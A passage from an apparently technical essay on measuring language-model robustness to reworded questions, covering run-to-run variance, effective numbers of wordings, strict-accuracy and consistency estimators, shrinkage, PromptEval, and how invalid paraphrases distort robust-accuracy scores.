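| 20 | 2 | 0.076 | yes |
| 10 | 4 | 0.095 | yes |
| 5 | 8 | 0.125 | yes, but V_b rests on five wordings |
| 1 | 40 | 0.261 | no |

*Own calculation, like the example above it.*

Even with two runs of each wording, a single item gives only a rough estimate of the split. If 4 of 20 pairs of runs disagree, the result is compatible with a true disagreement rate from 8% to 42%, and therefore a V_r from 0.04 to 0.21 (own calculation). Estimating the average split over many items makes more sense. A researcher could run every wording once and repeat only a random portion of them, which would keep most of the precision of single runs.

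### When repeats are worth their price

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied the same variance formula to programming tests, with problems in place of wordings. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems at a low temperature, mostly 0.3. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that varied most. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to measure the two variances, and that two or three runs are enough to do so.

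The 14% probably doesn't apply to wordings of one question. Programming problems differ a lot in difficulty, and about 80% of them had the same result on all five runs. Wordings of the same question should be more alike, so more of the variance should come from differences between runs. In the tungsten example, unlimited repeats of the same 20 wordings would narrow the interval by 37% compared with one run each (own calculation).

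New wordings also cost more than queries, because someone has to write and check them. If a new valid wording costs c_w and a query costs c_q, the best number of runs per wording in the formula that Zhou, Wen and colleagues use is

r* = √(V_r c_w / (V_b c_q)).

With the tungsten estimates, r* is about four if a wording costs ten times as much as a query (own calculation). A team that checks every paraphrase by hand may therefore do best to run each one several times, while a team that generates and filters paraphrases automatically should spend nearly all of its budget on new wordings.

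### How studies handle run-to-run variation

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could give only an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound is probably fairly close to the true effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero. It may be looser for GPT-5, but finding out how much looser would require repeated runs.

*The Instability of Safety* varied seeds and temperatures but not wording. It found that a single reply matched the most common verdict 92.5% of the time, but that figure combines four temperatures. A single reply matched the most common verdict among five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The single reply was one of the five, which raises the match slightly. These figures measure how reliable one run of a given prompt is, but a model that refuses a request in every run might still comply with a reworded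 version.

Repeating one wording can produce a precise estimate that doesn't hold for other wordings. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort statements about values and found that its estimates were fairly stable after three runs. But when the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the correlation between its average rankings across wordings was only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

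In a 2026 workshop paper, *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury varied the wording and repeated the runs. Eight open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 short news texts into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a strict data format. The models received four versions of the instructions, three times each, at temperature 0.2. The news texts stayed the same, so the results concern the wording of instructions, not questions.

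The repeated runs show that wording, rather than chance differences between runs, caused many of the formatting failures. Under the original instructions, Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the texts. When Maiti and Chowdhury compared the original with each of two rewordings, both replies contained usable JSON for only about 31% of the texts.

The chosen categories changed much less. Llama 3 8B picked the same category in all three runs of the original instructions for 87.8% of the texts. Two runs agree more often than three, and if every disagreement was two against one, two runs would agree on about 91.9% of the texts on average (own calculation). With two of the rewordings, the model picked the same category as under the original instructions for 91.9% and 93.9% of the texts, so these rewordings show no sign of changing the categories beyond ordinary run-to-run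 variation. The third, with 82.7% agreement, probably did change them. However, Maiti and Chowdhury report repeat stability only for the original instructions, so a reworded version could also vary more from run to run.

Ratings varied far more across paraphrases than across identical calls in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that rate recorded attempts at a task from images. The average standard deviation was 0.52 across paraphrases and 0.09 across identical calls, with ten identical calls for each of 300 pairs of attempt and instruction.

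Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, offer the neatest design for separating the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation. They tested 25 language models as judges of other models' output, on 880 items. Each judge received one version of the instructions twice and a reworded version twice. They then subtracted each judge's disagreement between runs of the same version from its disagreement between the two versions.

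If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and says yes with probability p₁ under one version and p₂ under the other, the expected excess disagreement is (p₁ − p₂)². Its average over two wordings drawn at random is 2V_b (own calculations). The subtraction therefore removes the run-to-run variance exactly.

Subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs doesn't make a noisy judge comparable with a steady one. Suppose a judge always answers yes to one wording and no to the other, so that the excess disagreement is 100%. If random noise reverses a fifth of its verdicts, the probabilities of a yes become 0.8 and 0.2, and the excess falls to 36% (own calculation). Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose repeated verdicts agree less than 90% of the time on a task. One judge appeared less sensitive to wording when they ran it inside an agent program than when they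 called it directly, because agreement between its repeated verdicts had fallen more than agreement across wordings.

### When wordings resemble each other

Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same wording, 20 wordings can provide much less information than 20 independent draws. If five of them are formal versions of the tungsten question and the model handles formal phrasing badly, it will tend to fail on all five.

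In the extreme case, all the wordings come from one generator. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question. With 1,000, they could have estimated θ very precisely for GPT-4o mini's wordings, but they still wouldn't have known how far this was from θ for wordings by people or other models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit in tests that language models grade. Part of the error comes from how particular judges rate particular systems, and only adding judges, not questions, will reduce it.

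When wordings come from several generators or styles, we can calculate how much the resemblance costs. Suppose there are k wordings in equal groups of n, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two wordings in the same group. Each result has variance v = θ(1 − θ). The sum of the results in one group has variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv, where the second part comes from the pairs that tend to succeed or fail together. Adding up the k/n independent groups and dividing by k² gives

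Var(θ̂) = (v/k) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The estimate is therefore only as precise as one from an *effective number* of independent wordings:

k_eff = k / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Twenty wordings in four groups of five with a ρ of 0.3 give as much information as 20/2.2, or about nine, independent wordings. If the model answers 18 of the 20 correctly, accounting for this widens the Wilson interval for θ from 0.70–0.97 to roughly 0.58–0.98 (own calculation). Repeated runs are a special case in which each group consists of r runs of one wording and ρ is V_b/(V_b + V_r). The 40 tungsten answers from 20 wordings then count as about 29 independent answers (own calculation).

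This correction applies only when the groups are a sample from a larger set. If we define the population as an equal mixture of exactly these four styles, the choice of styles no longer adds random error. The same 20 wordings then give about as much precision as 20/(1 − 0.3), or 29, independent wordings (own calculation). Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they treated all five runs of every problem as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

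The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. To estimate ρ, a researcher can compare how often two wordings of an item get different results when they come from the same group and when they come from different groups:

ρ = 1 − (disagreement within groups) / (disagreement between groups).

If the averages over many items are 14% and 20%, ρ is 0.3 (own calculation). One item with four groups is far too little data to estimate ρ.

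*Say It Another Way* (2025) gives some reason to expect that wordings of the same type share an effect. On questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, switching between active and passive voice lowered the accuracy of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. Averaging over several types of paraphrase hid such shifts. The paper measured these changes over whole sets of questions, so they don't give ρ for a single item.

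Using several paraphrase generators from one company may help less than it seems. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated judges from the same company as related, because they share training data and methods, two of the paper's four claims no longer held. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini may likewise write similar paraphrases, in which case their wordings belong in one group.

If ρ is 0.3, writing 20 more wordings in the same four styles raises the effective number of wordings from 9 to 11, while spreading them over four new styles raises it to 18 (own calculations).

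## How do estimates for single questions combine into a score for a whole test?

A test of 1,000 items with five wordings each gives 1,000 rough estimates of θ. Their mean estimates average accuracy precisely, because the errors on separate items largely cancel. The errors don't cancel for strict accuracy or P_C, which depend on powers of θ. Both scores change with the number of wordings even if the model stays the same.

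### Strict accuracy depends on k

An item passes k independent wordings with a chance of θ^k, so strict accuracy estimates the average of θ^k over items, E[θ^k]. To see how fast this falls, suppose that the items' values of θ follow a Beta(9,1) distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1, and this one has a mean of 0.90, with about 61% of items above 0.90 and 4% below 0.70. Its density is 9θ⁸, and averaging θ^k over it gives

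E[θ^k] = 9/(9 + k).

| Wordings per item | Strict accuracy | P_C calculated from the observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

*Own calculation for Beta(9,1) items. The true P_C is 0.84 in every row.*

The same model could get a strict score of 64% in a paper that tested it with 5 wordings and 31% in a paper that used 20. Someone who compared only the scores could easily conclude that the papers had tested different models and that the first was far more robust.

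The problem can also arise within one study. When Faghih and colleagues tried a second judge, the number of rewordings per GSM8K problem fell by nearly half. On Beta(9,1) items, a cut of that size would raise strict accuracy from about 0.49 to 0.63 (own calculation), even if every discarded wording had been valid. A rise in strict accuracy after stricter filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter removed bad wordings.

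The remedy is to choose a common number of wordings, m, and estimate E[θ^m] in every study. Suppose the model answered c of an item's k wordings correctly. If we pick m of the k at random, the chance that all m are among the correct ones is

C(c, m) / C(k, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Every group of m independent wordings is all correct with probability θ^m. Averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value, so the fraction estimates θ^m without bias.

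The tungsten item, with four correct answers out of five, scores 6/10 at m = 2, 4/10 at m = 3 and 0 at m = 5. Raising the observed share of correct answers, 0.8, to the same powers would give 0.64, 0.51 and 0.33, but this method overestimates on average. The test score at each m is the mean of the item scores at that m. A study with 20 wordings per item and one with 5 can then both report strict accuracy at m = 5, and both should get about 0.64 on the Beta(9,1) items. Any-wording accuracy has the same problem in reverse, and 1 − C(k − c, m)/C(k, m) corrects it.

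This makes the number of wordings comparable, but not the populations that they come from.

We also can't use the formula to extrapolate to more wordings than a study tested. With two wordings per item, we can estimate E[θ] and E[θ²], but strict accuracy at m = 20 depends on the whole distribution of θ. Suppose half the items have a θ of 0.99 and half have 0.81. This distribution has almost the same mean and variance as Beta(9,1), so we couldn't distinguish them using two wordings per item. Yet strict accuracy at m = 20 would be 0.42 for this distribution and 0.31 for Beta(9,1) (own calculation).

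### P_C is too high when k is small

P_C equals 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)], so it's natural to put each item's observed share θ̂ in place of θ. But the observed share varies around θ, and the average of θ̂(1 − θ̂) is only (k − 1)/k times the true value:

E[θ̂(1 − θ̂)] = θ − [θ² + θ(1 − θ)/k] = [(k − 1)/k] θ(1 − θ).

With five wordings and a θ of 0.8, this gives 0.128 instead of 0.16, so P_C is 0.74 instead of 0.68. The shortcut in effect pairs each wording with itself as well as with the others. These self-pairs always agree, and with five wordings they make up a fifth of all pairs.

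The correction is to multiply the average of θ̂(1 − θ̂) by k/(k − 1) before doubling it and subtracting it from 1. This is the same as counting only pairs of different wordings:

P_C for one item = [C(c, 2) + C(k − c, 2)] / C(k, 2).

The correction changes P_C for the four imaginary models in the first section's table from 1, 0.68, 0.872 and 0.808 to 1, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.76 (own calculation). The 0.60 is below 0.68, the theoretical minimum for 80% accuracy. An unbiased estimate can fall below the minimum by chance, and here it does because the imaginary model gets exactly four out of five answers right on every item, which real random draws would rarely produce.

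Srikanth and colleagues calculate P_C from the observed shares. They also report a "corrected" P_C, which adjusts for their deliberate mix of easy and hard problems but not for the small k. With seven to eight wordings per problem, the remaining bias is minor. Their most accurate model, RoBERTa, has a corrected P_C of around 0.9, and adjusting for k would lower it by about 0.01 (own calculation). The bias is much larger in studies with two or three wordings.

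### Error bars for the whole test

Wordings of the same item tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 items with five wordings each don't give 1,000 independent answers. The variance formula from the previous section also works for a whole test, with items in place of wordings and wordings in place of runs. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derived this version for n questions with k runs each, and it holds equally for k wordings:

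variance of average accuracy = Var(θ)/n + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nk).

Adding wordings reduces only the second term. If the model answered every item either always correctly or always incorrectly, that term would be zero, and five wordings would give no more precise an estimate of average accuracy than one.

A *clustered* standard error accounts for this without our having to estimate the two terms separately. We calculate one score per item and divide the standard deviation of these scores by √n. For the imaginary model with 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 correct answers, this gives a standard error of 0.155, nearly twice the 0.08 we'd get by treating the 25 answers as independent (own calculation). The method also works for strict accuracy at a common m and for the corrected P_C, since both are averages of item scores.

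Zhang and colleagues recommend a slightly different calculation, which overestimates the standard error when k is small. They replace Var(θ) with the variance of the observed item scores, which already includes the noise within items, so their formula counts this noise nearly twice. The error is negligible with their 50 runs per question. With five wordings and Beta(9,1) items, the standard error would be about 24% too large (own calculation).

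Their results also suggest that many items can share an error. They ran four open-weight models from 2024 on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B's best and worst runs differed by 2.3 points, about what independent errors would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 18.6 points, although independent errors would produce only about 3 (own calculation from the published standard errors). Perhaps a problem with something like the answer format affected an entire run. Clustering by item can't detect this, because it treats the items as independent of one another. The same problem arises when every question comes with the same instructions, because an unlucky choice of instructions can shift the whole score.

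### Two wordings are enough for an average

A test's average score can be precise even if the estimates for single questions are not. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that one sample per query gives an unbiased estimate, but with the highest variance where the agent succeeds about half the time. One wording per item is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, but measuring consistency requires at least two.

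With two wordings per item, the share of items whose two results match is an unbiased estimate of P_C. The table compares three ways of allocating 2,000 queries to Beta(9,1) items.

| Design | Standard error of average accuracy | Standard error of P_C | 95% lower bound on θ for an item with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 2 wordings each | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.22 |
| 200 items, 10 wordings each | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 0.74 |
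| 40 items, 50 wordings each | 1.6 points | 2.1 points | 0.94 |

*Own calculation.*

Spreading the queries over many items is the best of these designs for both averages, but it gives almost no information about any single item. Two correct answers out of two rule out only a θ below 0.22. Researchers who want to publish a robustness score should therefore usually add items, but listing the questions that a model answers reliably requires many wordings of each.

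A study with two wordings per question still has to report how often the two results match. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each model answered every original question and one paraphrase of it written by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases.

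On the harder set of 299 questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 75% to 69%. The paper says that most flips went from right to wrong but doesn't say how many there were. Given only the two accuracies, the results could match on anywhere from 44% to 94% of the questions. The drop is statistically reliable only if fewer than about 85 questions flipped in total, counting both directions, which can't be determined from the accuracies alone (own calculations).

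The size of the drop is uncertain for other reasons. When a paraphrase failed the automatic checks after several attempts, Navarro Carranza reused the original question, which hides part of any effect. If this happened on a fifth of the questions, a six-point drop overall would mean a 7.5-point drop on the questions that changed (own calculation). The checks covered only length and whether the text had changed, and manual inspection found paraphrases that had added or lost information, which would make the measured drop too large.

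A study that tests its sample size may be testing the number of questions or the number of wordings per question. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) chose 16 prompts per dataset. They drew between 4 and 128 questions from TruthfulQA and picked the smallest number at which their estimates of the spread between questions stabilized. They didn't vary the number of wordings, so their result can't justify using 16 wordings of one question.

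Their measures also track changes in the model's output, such as how many words two replies share, rather than whether the answer is correct. Even for these measures, 16 questions can leave a wide margin of error. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's instability score based on shared words averaged 0.283, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions. The 95% interval for that average is about 0.12 to 0.44 (own calculation). Omar and colleagues acknowledge that rare or worst-case failures may require larger samples.

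### Borrowing strength from other items

If most items on a test are stable, ten correct answers out of ten are stronger evidence of stability than they would be on their own. *Shrinkage* uses this by combining an item's own results with what the other items suggest. A Beta prior makes the calculation simple, because its two parameters act like earlier correct and wrong answers. With a Beta(9,1) prior and c correct answers out of k, the estimate of θ is

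(c + 9)/(k + 10).

The estimate for the tungsten item rises from 0.80 to 0.87. If an item has ten correct answers out of ten, θ is above 0.85 with 95% probability. A flat prior, which treats all values of θ as equally likely, lowers this bound to 0.76, and the item would then need about 18 correct answers in a row to reach 0.85 (own calculations).

Researchers can estimate the prior from the test itself. If A is average accuracy and V is the variance of θ between items, the two Beta parameters add up to A(1 − A)/V − 1, and the first parameter is A times that sum. The variance of the observed shares θ̂ overstates V, so we first subtract the average of θ̂(1 − θ̂)/(k − 1) from it. Two wordings per item are enough for this if the test has many items.

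A drawback of shrinkage is that it pulls unusual items towards the rest. An item with one correct answer out of five gets an estimate of 0.67 instead of 0.20, because the prior counts as much as ten extra answers. If the item's θ really is 0.20, the estimate would still be about 0.32 after 50 wordings (own calculations). Shrinkage reduces the average error over all items if the prior is about right, but it can hide the few items that a researcher most needs to find, so it makes sense to publish the raw counts next to the shrunken estimates.

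Beta(9,1) is also probably the wrong shape for many tests, because it gives almost no probability to items that a model can't answer at all. GPT-4.1 failed every wording of 14.3% of the TruthfulQA questions that Faghih and colleagues gave it, which would practically never happen if θ followed Beta(9,1). Zhang and colleagues found that success rates on repeated runs clustered near 0 and 1 on GSM8K but spread across the whole range on three benchmarks that demand more reasoning, so a prior that suits one test may be badly wrong for another. A prior with a separate group for items the model always fails would avoid the worst errors.

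### PromptEval fills in the answers it didn't collect

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds every question on a benchmark. Running 100 templates on every question would take 100 times as many model runs as an ordinary evaluation. The paper's method, PromptEval, runs a small share of the template-question combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

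PromptEval samples templates and questions evenly. At each step, it picks one of the templates it has used least and pairs it with one of the questions it has used least. With a budget equal to two ordinary evaluations, each question appears with about two of the 100 templates, and each template with about 2% of the questions.

PromptEval then fits the Rasch model from the discussion of difficulty, with templates in place of students. Each template t has a value a_t for how well it works for the tested language model, and each question i has a difficulty d_i. Fitting a separate value for every template and every question takes a lot of data, so PromptEval can instead predict these values from features, such as the embedding of a template's text. A template's score combines the collected answers with the predicted probabilities that the missing answers would be correct.

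The result is a distribution of 100 template scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. They report accurate estimates of these percentiles on MMLU from twice as many model answers as an ordinary evaluation uses. They also prove that, under some conditions on the model, the estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and questions grow.

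PromptEval is a good way to estimate how much a benchmark score depends on the template, but it doesn't measure the stability of single items. In its formula, a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. If one template makes a model fail on tungsten and succeed on gold, and another does the reverse, no values of a_t and d_i can represent this. Such reversals partly cancel in a template's total score, so the percentiles may still be accurate, but an item's θ should reflect them.

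Paraphrases written separately for each question also lack a shared template, so the third wording of the tungsten question doesn't correspond to the third wording of a question about France. A researcher could still use the model if the generator followed the same cues, such as "formal" or "compressed", for every question, because each cue could then have its own a_t.

A later paper, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), covers models that rate other models' output on a scale. Each version of the judging prompt (original, typo, extra line break or paraphrase) has its own set of parameters, but all versions share one hidden quality value for each piece of output. Versions can therefore differ in how strict they are and in how sharply they separate good output from bad. The PromptEval formula doesn't allow the second difference.

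ReliableEval, mentioned earlier, addresses how many random prompts a benchmark score needs. If every question is asked with each prompt, and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of s points, the average over r random prompts has a standard error of s/√r. If s is 2 points, it takes 16 prompts to estimate the average score within one point at 95% confidence (own calculation).

### Does consistency come free with accuracy?

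In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model masters a task, it becomes robust on it too. They conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Their main evidence is a strong correlation between accuracy and consistency across nine open-weight models and six datasets.

Part of any such correlation is arithmetic, because the minimum P_C from the first section, A² + (1 − A)², depends on average accuracy A. Average accuracy in this study ranged from 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 97% on IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive. The minimum P_C is therefore about 0.51 on GPQA and 0.94 on IMDB (own calculation). Even a model whose every error depended on wording would appear more consistent on easier tasks.

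We can remove the effect of the floor by asking how far P_C has risen from its minimum towards 1:

(P_C − floor)/(1 − floor) = Var(θ)/[A(1 − A)].

The right-hand side is the between-item share of the variance from the first section. If this share rose with accuracy, it would be real evidence that mastery makes answers more stable. Srikanth and colleagues make a similar comparison by plotting P_C against accuracy, with curves for the floor and for several fixed shares of the variance.

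Instead of using P_C, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count an item as robust only if the model gives the same output in all 24 configurations, which combine two versions of the template, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of random noise and two temperatures. Accuracy sets a much lower minimum for this score than for P_C. With 24 configurations, a model can be right 95% of the time and still change its output at least once on every item. On IMDB, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the items, so the arithmetic of P_C doesn't explain the paper's result.

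They compare this with a random baseline of 33% to 54% and conclude that chance can't explain the consistency. But the baseline assumes that every item has the same success rate, which gives the lowest possible share of items that are right in all configurations for a given accuracy. Exceeding the baseline therefore shows mainly that some items are harder than others. Suppose a model always succeeds on 90% of items and has a θ of 0.7 on the rest. Its accuracy is 97%, and it is right in all 24 configurations on 90% of the items, far above the baseline of 48% (own calculation), although a tenth of its items are fragile.

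Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 model-dataset pairs, in large part because the datasets varied widely in difficulty. Models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%.

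The paper's supporting evidence comes from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which defines robustness by how much the score on an item varies. On its FinQA dataset, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of 14 models, with 4% of questions correct, but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. The correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.11 across all 14 models and 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B (own calculation from the published table). A model that fails in every configuration has a perfectly stable score and would also have a P_C of 1.

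Consistent failure can also mean that the test question is faulty. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in at most 10% of runs while still giving much the same answer. They found 18, and on manual review judged 8 of them (44.4%) to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Consistent answers to such questions raise a robustness score that measures only consistency, but wrong answers lower strict accuracy.

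The advice to measure robustness less seems premature for reworded questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues paraphrased the template once per dataset and left the question text unchanged, so their results don't show how θ behaves when the question is reworded. They are right that flips must be rare on average when accuracy is close to 100%. But even items with a θ of 0.99 often fail at least once in 59 wordings, so it is still necessary to state k for a saturated test.

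## How do invalid wordings and grading errors distort robust-accuracy scores?

Estimating strict accuracy at a common number of wordings makes studies comparable only if the wordings are valid. If one of an item's ten wordings asks about titanium instead of tungsten, a model that answers all ten correctly still scores only 90% on average accuracy and zero on strict accuracy for that item.

### How the damage grows with k

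Let ε be the invalid rate, the share of wordings in a perturbation set that are invalid. Assume that each wording is invalid with probability ε, independently of the others, and that the grader always marks the answer to an invalid wording wrong. A model with stability probability θ on valid wordings then gets a random wording right with probability θ(1 − ε), and its chance of k correct answers out of k is

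[θ(1 − ε)]^k = θ^k (1 − ε)^k.

Invalid wordings therefore multiply average accuracy by 1 − ε and strict accuracy by (1 − ε)^k. The table shows the effect on items that the model answers correctly in every valid wording.

| Invalid rate ε | Loss of average accuracy | Stable items that look fragile, k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 points | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 1 point | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
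| 2% | 2 points | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 5 points | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

*Own calculation. If the original is one of the wordings, k counts only the rewordings.*

If 2% of wordings are invalid and each item has ten wordings, 18% of perfectly stable items look fragile, while average accuracy falls by only 2 points. Someone who saw the strict score fall much further than the average would probably conclude that the model's answers often change with rewording. An audit of the wordings has to be quite precise to rule out this error. Romanou and colleagues reported an invalid rate of 0.2% for their word-level changes, but their experts' disagreements implied a rate closer to 6%. With ten wordings, 2% of stable items would look fragile at the reported rate and 46% at the higher one (own calculation).

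Invalid wordings lower P_C much less. For a stable item, P_C falls from 1 to about 1 − 2ε, or 0.96 at an invalid rate of 2%, regardless of the number of wordings. Any-wording accuracy hardly changes, because one valid wording is enough for an item to pass.

Invalid wordings distort scores more as models improve, because better models make fewer real mistakes while the number of invalid wordings stays the same. If 2% of wordings are invalid, they cause 9% of the failures of a model that answers 80% of valid wordings correctly, and 67% of the failures of a model that answers 99% correctly (own calculation).

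Assuming that a model always loses a mark on an invalid wording is too pessimistic for some errors, such as the missing year in the French president question. If a stable model still gives the recorded answer on half of its invalid wordings, its score falls by as much as it would if the invalid rate were half as high and the model missed every invalid wording.

### Allowing a miss

A simple defence against invalid wordings is to count an item as stable if the model answers at least nine of ten wordings correctly, instead of all ten. If 2% of wordings are invalid, this lowers the share of stable items that look fragile from 18% to 1.6%. It also counts more fragile items as stable. With no invalid wordings, an item with a θ of 0.9 has a 35% chance of passing if all ten answers must be correct and a 74% chance if nine are enough. For a θ of 0.8, the chance rises from 11% to 38% (own calculations).

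*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) proposes a tolerant score of this kind, G-Pass@k, for repeated runs of one prompt. The researcher chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the score is the chance that at least a share τ of k answers is correct. Setting τ to 1 gives the strict rule, which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) calls Pass^k. That paper also notes that models' scores on mathematics benchmarks drop substantially under stricter stability requirements. Some of that drop occurs because θ^k falls as k grows.

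The same idea works for wordings. If the model answered c of an item's k wordings correctly, the chance that at least t of m randomly chosen wordings are among the correct ones is

Σ C(c, j) C(k − c, m − j) / C(k, m), summed over j from t to m.

When t equals m, this formula gives strict accuracy at a common m. The tungsten item, with four correct answers out of five, scores 0.2 if the model must answer all four sampled wordings correctly and 1 if three of the four are enough (own calculation).

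Tolerating one failure in ten helps only when invalid wordings are scattered across items. Suppose the invalid rate is still 2%, but the invalid wordings all belong to items in which half the wordings are invalid. Only 4% of items are then affected, so strict accuracy loses 4% of the stable items instead of 18%. The nine-of-ten rule also loses these items, so its error rises from 1.6% to 4%. In the extreme case, where every wording of 2% of the items is invalid, those items look consistently wrong instead of fragile, and neither rule helps.

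Invalid wordings probably cluster in certain questions, because long or ambiguous questions are harder to reword. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 generated paraphrases from four test sets. Six stopped mid-sentence, and all six came from GSM8K, which had the longest questions. Thirteen (3.25%) contained different numbers from the original, although the generator had instructions to preserve every number.

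A changed number doesn't always invalidate a problem. In one paraphrase, "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" became "the remaining 3". The answer stays the same, but the problem is easier because the generator already did the subtraction. Comparing numbers also misses errors that don't change them, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". The 3.25% is therefore a warning sign, not an estimate of ε.

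### How much of GPT-4.1's instability could be invalid wordings?

Faghih and colleagues applied human checks and stricter filters to GSM8K, and their results allow a rough test of these effects. The table shows the accuracies of six models. It also shows the *mismatch rate* before and after GPT-5 was added alongside GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of the paraphrases. The mismatch rate is the share of problems on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the most common verdict across wordings.

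| Model | Original | Average | Strict | Mismatch, one judge | Mismatch, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.9 | 89.6 | 70.0 | 2.66 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 89.2 | 68.8 | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 67.9 | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 39.3 | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 22.2 | 17.70 | 18.78 |

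*All values are percentages from Faghih and colleagues.*

Another table in the paper gives GPT-4.1 a strict accuracy of 87.2%, which can't be right if the other published results are. GPT-4.1 answered at least one wording correctly on 96.5% of the problems, so a strict accuracy of 87.2% would leave only 9.3% of the problems with mixed results. Even if half the wordings of each mixed problem were answered correctly, two random wordings of the same problem would receive different verdicts less than 5% of the time (own calculation), but the paper reports 8%. The 70.0% strict accuracy is consistent with both the 96.5% and the 8%.

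Models of very different strength lost similar amounts on average. Nine of the 13 models in the main comparison lost between 4 and 6 points, and the rest lost between 3.3 and 6.4. A fixed share of wordings that every model fails would produce roughly equal losses like these. Harder wordings alone would not produce this pattern. On the logistic scale, a shift in difficulty that lowers Qwen-3 0.6B's score by the observed 4.4 points would lower GPT-4.1's by only about 1.1 (own calculation), but GPT-4.1 lost 4.3.

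The strongest models also seem to reach a common ceiling. With long step-by-step reasoning switched on, the Qwen-3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all averaged between 90.5% and 91.1% accuracy, and their strict scores were all between 71.1% and 74.2%. If the remaining failures came from sensitivity to wording, the largest model would probably have fewer of them than the smallest, which is one-eighth its size. The models may share a weakness from their training, but it seems at least as likely that some rewordings do not match their recorded answers.

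The human checks are consistent with such a set. Annotators judged 380 GSM8K pairs and agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of them, the lowest agreement of the four datasets. If all 380 pairs had passed the filter, as the paper's description suggests, the annotators rejected about 29 of them, or 7.6%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 11% (own calculation).

Far fewer invalid wordings would be enough to explain GPT-4.1's strict score. Suppose the model were perfectly stable on the 94.0% of problems it solved in the original wording, and invalid wordings were scattered independently. With an average of 8.44 rewordings per problem, an invalid rate of 3.4% would then lower its strict accuracy to 70.0%. A rate of about 5.1% would be needed to explain the fall in its average accuracy (own calculations). Moderate clustering of invalid wordings would reconcile the two rates, because clustered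 errors lower a strict score less. Both rates are below 7.6%.

This calculation shows that the gap between 94.0% and 70.0% could come mostly from the test, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is stable. The annotators applied a strict standard, which a pair can fail while the recorded answer stays correct. The 7.6% figure must overstate the share of wordings that made GPT-4.1 lose a mark. If that many had done so, scattered independently, its strict score would have fallen to about 48% (own calculation) instead of 70.0%.

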